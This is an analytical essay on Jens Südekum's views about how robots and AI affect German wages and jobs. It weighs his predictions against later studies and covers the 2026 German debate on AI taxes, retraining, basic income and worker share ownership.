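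The evidence on the wage share changed more between the working paper and the journal article. In the working paper, productivity rose in regions exposed to robots but average wages did not, so Dauth and colleagues concluded that robots were contributing to the fall in the wage share. Südekum repeated this conclusion in 2018, and it is an important reason for his interest in who owns the machines. The journal article reports no estimate for the wage share. Only the working paper now supports his claim about robots and the wage share, though the omission doesn't refute it.

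### From robots to AI

In 2018 Südekum extended these findings to AI in one paragraph. He wrote that learning algorithms would affect other industries and occupations, for example in services, but he expected them to work in much the same way as robots. He added that the wage losses could be larger, though nobody could reliably predict this.

He and his co-authors were more cautious in the 2021 article, where they wrote that the effects of AI would also depend on how labour market institutions developed. TH Wildau reproduces a three-sentence summary of his 2023 interview with SWR, in which he expects change in any case because AI has so many uses. The summary doesn't cover wages, young people, or whether he still expected AI to follow the same pattern as robots.

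There are good reasons to doubt that AI will repeat this pattern. Young Germans who missed out on factory jobs found work in services, and business services accounted for nearly nine tenths of the new service jobs. More of them also had degrees. Generative AI can do parts of the work in both business services and graduate jobs. In 2018, Südekum counted mobile and highly qualified workers among the winners, but writers, translators, programmers and scientists now rank among the occupations most exposed to generative AI. A high substitution potential doesn't mean that these jobs will disappear, but a degree offers less protection against AI than it did against robots.

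Workers already in their jobs may also have less protection from AI than they had from robots. Unions and works councils are generally weaker in private services than in car plants, and the robot study found larger losses of manufacturing jobs where unions were weak. And a firm can roll out software to thousands of desks much faster than it can rebuild a production line, which leaves less time to adjust through retirement and reduced hiring.

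### Entry-level hiring in a weak economy

So far, the German evidence looks more like the robot pattern than like mass unemployment. The 2026 review cited in the previous section found no general fall in employment from AI, only a small but growing negative effect among the young. The work researcher Hans Rusinek offered an explanation in an interview with Handelsblatt (2026). He argues that new recruits have always been an investment, but now take longer to bring a firm measurable value because generative AI can do the simple work they used to start with. If he is right, AI makes beginners less attractive to hire even when it can't replace an experienced colleague.

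But the German economy was also weak. Output shrank in 2023 and 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT, and registered unemployment passed three million in August 2025. Firms in a slump often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so a recession also affects people entering the job market first. A fall in entry-level job adverts since 2023 therefore isn't enough on its own to establish AI's effect.

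Applying the robot study's logic to occupations is one way to separate the effect of AI from that of the economy. Suppose that job adverts for beginners fall by 30% in occupations with high exposure to AI and by 20% in those with low exposure. If the slump alone would have hit both groups equally, AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of the fall in the high-exposure group and the economy for the other 20. That condition is hard to meet, because software firms and banks have their own booms and slumps. Comparing beginners with experienced workers in the same occupations would help, since a general fall in demand for programmers should affect experienced ones too.

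Wages are harder to judge because neither Rusinek's argument nor the finding on young people's employment covers pay, where Südekum expected the main damage. His record on AI looks reasonable on total employment, but no German study comparable to the robot study has yet tested his central prediction.

### The forecast of 800,000 jobs

In a newspaper interview in November 2026, Andrea Nahles forecast that 800,000 jobs would be lost to AI over 15 years and about as many created. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya’da yapay zekanın 15 yılda 800 bin işi değiştirmesi bekleniyor*, she expects companies that provide services to other businesses, and analytical jobs in banks and insurance, to be hit harder than most. She also said that young graduates were taking longer to find work, partly because of the weak economy.

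Nahles agrees with Südekum on the total number of jobs but not on where the new ones would come from. Business services created most of the jobs that replaced those lost to robots, but she expects them to be among the main losers from AI, so other industries would have to create the new jobs.

The losses would also come faster, since 800,000 jobs in 15 years is about 53,000 a year, roughly four times the annual rate Südekum reported for robots in manufacturing. The total is still less than 2% of a workforce of about 45 million, and many people will retire over that period. Such a forecast depends on assumptions about how much computing capacity Germany will have and how quickly each industry will invest, and faster adoption would bring the losses sooner. Even if there are as many new jobs as lost ones, the forecast would not count the pay cut of a bank analyst who has to take a job at two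 thirds of their old salary, which is the kind of loss Südekum warned about.

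## Training, robot taxes, basic income and ownership

If machines push down middle wages, Germany's usual remedy is to redistribute income from those who gain to those who lose. In his 2018 paper, Südekum acknowledged that this had worked fairly well. Since 1980, taxes and transfers had offset much more of the growing inequality in market incomes in Germany than in the United States. He doubted that they could offset another large increase, because most German redistribution runs through social insurance, which wage contributions fund.

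In a hypothetical economy where wages make up €70 of every €100 of national income and contributions take 40% of wages, social insurance receives €28. If the wage share falls to 65%, it receives €26, and the contribution rate has to rise to about 43% to bring in €28 again. The higher rate makes workers more expensive compared with machines, for which employers pay no contributions.

Südekum therefore wanted policy to act on the primary distribution of income, before taxes and transfers. But the argument doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a shrinking wage share is also a reason to fund the welfare state from profits instead of wages. Much of Germany's 2026 debate about taxing AI starts from that idea.

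### Superstar firms and ordinary ones

Südekum's proposals on pay and training both depend on his analysis of superstar firms. According to OECD figures he cites, productivity rose by 40% among the most productive 5% of firms between 2001 and 2013 but barely rose among the rest. The leaders adopt new technology first and attract the most capable staff, which widens their lead. They pay better than other firms but spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages.

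The growth of superstar firms can lower the overall wage share even if each firm keeps paying the same share of its income in wages. Suppose an ordinary firm and a superstar firm each generate €100 million of income, and the first pays 70% of it in wages and the second 40%. Their combined wage share is 55%. If the superstar firm then grows to €150 million and the ordinary firm shrinks to €50 million, the combined share drops to 47.5%.

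Südekum thought one of the most important remedies was for pay to rise with productivity, and he blamed weaker unions for part of the gap between them. But he thought union power could do little about superstar firms. A pay rise at Google would go to people who already earn well and do nothing for workers at ordinary firms with stagnant productivity. His proposal also conflicts with his account of the robot years, when he thought unions had accepted lower pay to protect jobs. A union that insists on its full share of productivity gains has less to trade for job security.

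Südekum wanted more digitalisation, and for ordinary firms he proposed *productivity diffusion*, the spread of new technology from leading firms to the rest. A dense network of universities of applied sciences and training centres would help local companies make small improvements with existing technology. He said in his 2019 talk to the electrical industry that digitalisation caused problems at the firms that had fallen behind, not at the technology leaders.

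The best objection comes from his own 2017 working paper on robots, in which productivity rose in the exposed regions but average wages did not. If the same happens when ordinary firms catch up, diffusion will narrow the gap between firms without shifting any income from profits to wages. Their workers would gain more if firms had to compete for staff, which is more likely as the workforce ages.

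His 2018 programme also has no proposal for competition law, although he names the concentration of market power as a cause of the falling wage share. IZA's *AI and automation* favours regulation over taxes and transfers as an answer to market concentration. Südekum came closer to this view in 2019, when he warned against looser merger rules.

### Education and retraining

The colleges that help local firms would also retrain workers, so Südekum spoke of a "double dividend". Ideally, people in threatened occupations would retrain before losing their jobs and move into work that machines were less likely to take over. He gave schools a high priority because education brings a higher return the earlier it starts. He wanted pupils to memorise less and practise creativity, empathy and working with others, and said parents' income should not decide who gets into the best schools and universities.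 He left the teaching methods to educators.

All this would cost a lot of public money. The "Future Fund for Germany" in Südekum's Düsseldorf slides was meant to pay for this kind of infrastructure. In the paper he added that the spending would partly pay for itself through growth, and that the state could borrow very cheaply. Borrowing has become more expensive since then, so the plan now relies more on growth.

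Teutloff and Braesemann (2025), in *Resilienz statt Reskilling* ("Resilience instead of reskilling"), think no one can predict which particular skills employers will want in five or ten years, so they doubt that anyone knows what to retrain people for. If a bookkeeper retrains as a financial adviser and AI takes over that job too, the retraining was wasted. Their data from a large online platform for freelancers show how quickly demand can change. After the release of ChatGPT, demand for work that AI could replace directly, such as simple web texts and translations, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by about a quarter.

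They would rather teach people to think critically and keep learning, make it easier to move between industries, and guarantee people an income while they change careers. Much of this fits Südekum's ideas for schools, but they disagree with him about adults, because his plan requires someone to identify the safer occupations in advance. Only part of his own list from 2018 has held up. Creativity looked like a human strength then, but writers are now among the people most exposed to AI.

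Changing occupations can be expensive even when the new occupation is safe. In *Beschäftigung im Strukturwandel*, a study for the research institute DIW, Kroeger and Boddin (2026) used social security records from 1975 to 2019 to follow production workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs and compare their daily pay with that of workers unaffected by mass layoffs. The right-hand column of the table adjusts for some firms paying all their workers more than other firms do.

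| First job after the layoff | Loss of pay | Loss after allowing for the firm's pay level |
|---|---|---|
| Production work in manufacturing | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Service work in manufacturing | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Production work in a service firm | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Service work in a service firm | 29.9% | 17.0% |

(The estimates are in logarithms, so the two largest losses are really about 26% and 16%.)

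A mechanic who leaves a factory to repair machines for a service company therefore keeps most of their pay, and loses the rest mainly because the new employer pays everybody less. People who change both occupation and sector do far worse, though part of that gap may reflect differences between the workers themselves. A mass layoff affects good and bad workers alike, but those who end up in unfamiliar service jobs may have been the ones with the fewest offers. People who retrain through a well-chosen course would thus not necessarily lose a quarter of their pay.

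Kroeger and Boddin want employment offices and firms to step in before layoffs start and help people find similar work elsewhere. They recommend the Federal Employment Agency's existing platforms, which connect companies that are cutting staff with companies that are hiring. This supports Südekum's view that help should come early, but not his view of where workers should go. He wanted to move people away from threatened work, while Kroeger and Boddin find that people keep most of their pay if they stay in similar work.

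For factory workers the two aims are often compatible, because a welder's skills remain useful when a car plant closes. They are harder to combine for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Teutloff and Braesemann point out that AI affects jobs with similar requirements in similar ways, so a clerk who moves to a similar job to protect their pay may find that AI is about to change that job too. Retraining as a nurse would be safer, but little of the clerk's experience would count.

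### Taxing robots and AI

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in a 2017 interview with Quartz, and German companies still bring it up. The financial services firm MLP does so in a commentary on pensions, *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026). Südekum presented the distributional case for the tax, which is that it makes automation more expensive and slows it down, so profits rise less and wages in the middle fall less. The tax acts on the primary distribution, as his own principle requires.

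Südekum still rejected a robot tax. He asked what counts as a robot, and how a tax on all capital would differ from the corporate tax that firms already pay. Companies could also move production abroad unless governments coordinated their taxes, and in his Düsseldorf slides he called such coordination prohibitively expensive. His most basic objection was about growth. He wrote that a robot tax keeps the cake small so that the slices don't become more unequal. By 2019 he was calling supporters of the tax the machine-breakers of the 21st century.

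Defining a robot for tax purposes is a serious problem. A tax that used the robot study's definition would apply to a welding arm but not to a program that settles insurance claims. The comparison with machine-breakers is less fair, because a tax of a few percent would not stop a firm from buying a robot that saved it a lot of money.

In a footnote, Südekum describes a model by the economist Thümmel in which a robot tax can be the best policy. In the model, society wants to redistribute income, but high earners respond more and more strongly to taxation as technology increases inequality. Suppose the state takes 50% of a top income of €100,000 and raises the rate to 60%. If the person's taxable income stays the same, revenue rises from €50,000 to €60,000. If they work less or report less, and their taxable income falls to €80,000, revenue drops to €48,000. When taxing high incomes works this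 badly, taxing the robots that increase inequality can be better.

Südekum replied that the model leaves out the effects of digitalisation on growth over time. That is a fair criticism, and it probably means the best tax rate is lower than the model implies, though not necessarily zero. He gave no estimate of how much a low tax would reduce growth. In a text on AI and jobs, the Universität Graz also accepts that a robot tax would reduce growth, but it reaches a milder conclusion. It would keep the tax in reserve, as low as possible, because slower technical change also means less disruption for workers.

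The question returned to German politics in 2026. In August, Höfgen argued in *Automatisierung und Mehrwert* (2026) for taxing the productivity gains from robots so that everyone benefits. In September, the SPD's parliamentary group proposed taxing AI profits more heavily (*SPD will KI-Gewinne stärker besteuern*, 2026). The liberal FDP opposed the plan (*FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab*, 2026).

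Then the Christian Democratic digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in an interview published on 13 October that Germany must tax the "extremely high revenue" from AI. He wanted to use the money to retrain people for fields such as the skilled trades or care work. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* that he backed away the same day, saying he wasn't talking about new taxes. He never named a rate or a date. Jirmann and Hauser (2026) write in *Debatte* that the governing coalition was divided by late November. Wildberger and the education minister, Karin Prien, had spoken in favour of an AI tax, Chancellor Merz and the economics minister were against it, and Klingbeil wanted his ministry to examine the proposals.

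Südekum advises Klingbeil, but he appears to have taken no public position on any of the plans. His 2018 objections aren't a reliable guide to his view, because they apply to some of the plans much better than to others. A tax on AI revenue would probably make AI more expensive for the companies that use it, including the ordinary firms that he wanted to adopt new technology faster. The experts interviewed in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) also saw the tax as a threat to small and medium-sized businesses.

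A tax on unusually high profits can be collected without defining a robot or an AI system. Jirmann, who works for a tax justice network, thinks an AI tax doesn't address the problem. She would rather tax excess profits and billionaires, and stop companies from shifting profits abroad. Südekum's worry about relocation still applies to her plan, but his complaint about holding back technology applies much less, because the excess profits tax falls on firms that are already making a lot of money.

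### Basic income

Precht wanted an unconditional basic income to address the mass unemployment he predicted. If machines do most of the work, people need an income that doesn't depend on a job. One figure in the debate was €1,500 a month, which would replace benefits such as the state pension and child benefit. Paying that to about 83 million residents would cost roughly €1.5 trillion a year, more than two fifths of German economic output in 2018. The net cost would be lower, because the state would save on the old benefits and take part of the money back in tax.

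Südekum thought the proposal wrongly assumed that work would run out. This is a good reply to Precht, but not to everyone who wants a basic income. Südekum expected wages in the middle to fall, and a monthly payment would help people on lower wages even if no one was unemployed. It would also make badly paid jobs easier to turn down, so more people might leave the labour market, which he already feared. The researchers in IZA's summary reject a basic income because it would weaken the incentives to work and learn.

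He also doubted that people who lose out from digitalisation would want to live on transfers. In Germany, he wrote, people see their job as a source of meaning as well as money. He called this an impression and offered no data. But people could keep a basic income when they took a job, unlike unemployment benefit.

Inequality at the top bothered Südekum most. With a basic income, large parts of society might live on the payment alone while the gap between them and the owners of capital kept widening. He doubted that such a society would be stable. If high taxes on profits and inheritances financed the basic income, the gap would widen less, although he would then object that the state was again correcting market incomes after the fact.

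### Who owns the robots

Südekum's alternative was to spread ownership. He explained it with a small country that sells its goods on the world market, where one man, "Herr K", owns every robot and every firm, and everyone else lives on wages. Digitalisation lowers the demand for labour, so wages fall and Herr K's profits rise. If a public company owned the robots instead, and everyone in the country held an equal number of its shares, wages would still fall, but dividends would more than make up for the loss.

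He gave no figures, so the ones below are only an illustration for a country of 100 workers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 100 | 80 |
| Total profits | 50 | 90 |
| Income per worker if Herr K owns everything | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Income per worker with equal shares | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Ownership doesn't have to be perfectly equal for workers to gain. If *s* is a worker's holding as a fraction of an equal share, their income changes by

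*−0.2 + 0.4s*,

so half of an equal share is enough to break even. Südekum cites OECD figures that put just under 60% of such wealth in Germany in the hands of the richest tenth of households. The other nine tenths therefore hold about 45% of an equal share on average, and with these numbers they would come out slightly behind. That average includes many households that own no shares at all and would lose the full 0.2. In the United States, where the richest tenth own about 80%, the average for everyone else would be a loss of about 0.11.

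The example is hard to reconcile with his criticism of basic income, because a dividend from equal shares is also a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. From his point of view, though, the dividend has the advantages that it grows with profits, so the gap between the owners of capital and everyone else can't keep widening, and that parliament can't cut a shareholder's property right as easily as a benefit.

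How workers would get the shares is a harder question. Südekum did not want to expropriate Herr K, and suggested that firms could gradually pay part of people's wages in shares. But he saw that anyone who expects profits to rise can already buy shares with their wages, so the scheme only adds something if the state or the employer subsidises it. Stock market pricing makes this problem worse, because if investors already expect AI to raise profits, share prices reflect that, and a worker who pays full price gets no special benefit from the boom. The gain would have to come from the subsidy. If taxpayers fund it, the plan partly relies on the redistribution through the budget that he hoped to avoid. He defended state subsidies by arguing that they would replace other kinds of redistribution.

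He was also unsure which shares people should own. Shares in their own firm might make workers more committed to it, but if it failed they could lose both their job and their savings. He leaned towards a broad portfolio with somewhat more of the worker's own company. Ideally the whole population would own part of the superstar firms, where profits grow fastest, but he didn't expect their owners to give up their stakes. But anyone can buy shares in Amazon or Google's parent company, so the price is the larger obstacle for firms like these.

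Südekum did not discuss another difficulty. In the example, everyone in the country owns the robots, whereas employee ownership reaches only people with jobs and gives most to those whose firms do well. The young people who missed out on factory jobs when robots arrived would have received no shares in those factories. A public fund that held shares for all residents would come closer to the example. The Future Fund in his slides was instead meant to invest in infrastructure, and he listed employee shares as a separate proposal. He described employee ownership as an idea worth pursuing, with many basic questions still open.

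### The government's reform agenda

In his ntv interview defending the government's reform agenda, Südekum described the shrinking workforce as the main brake on German growth, according to osna.fm. His remedy included new technology, investment, and more people working and working more. He expected the extra growth to keep the government's debts and special funds sustainable.

In these remarks, Südekum discusses technology only as a source of growth, whereas in 2018 he cared as much about how to divide the economy's output as about its size. One of his earlier reasons for calm was that a smaller workforce would protect wages if machines reduced the demand for labour, but some of the agenda's reforms are meant to get people to work more. That need not lower anyone's pay as long as firms are short of staff. If AI cuts the demand for office workers while the reforms add to their number, the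 extra workers would push their wages down further.
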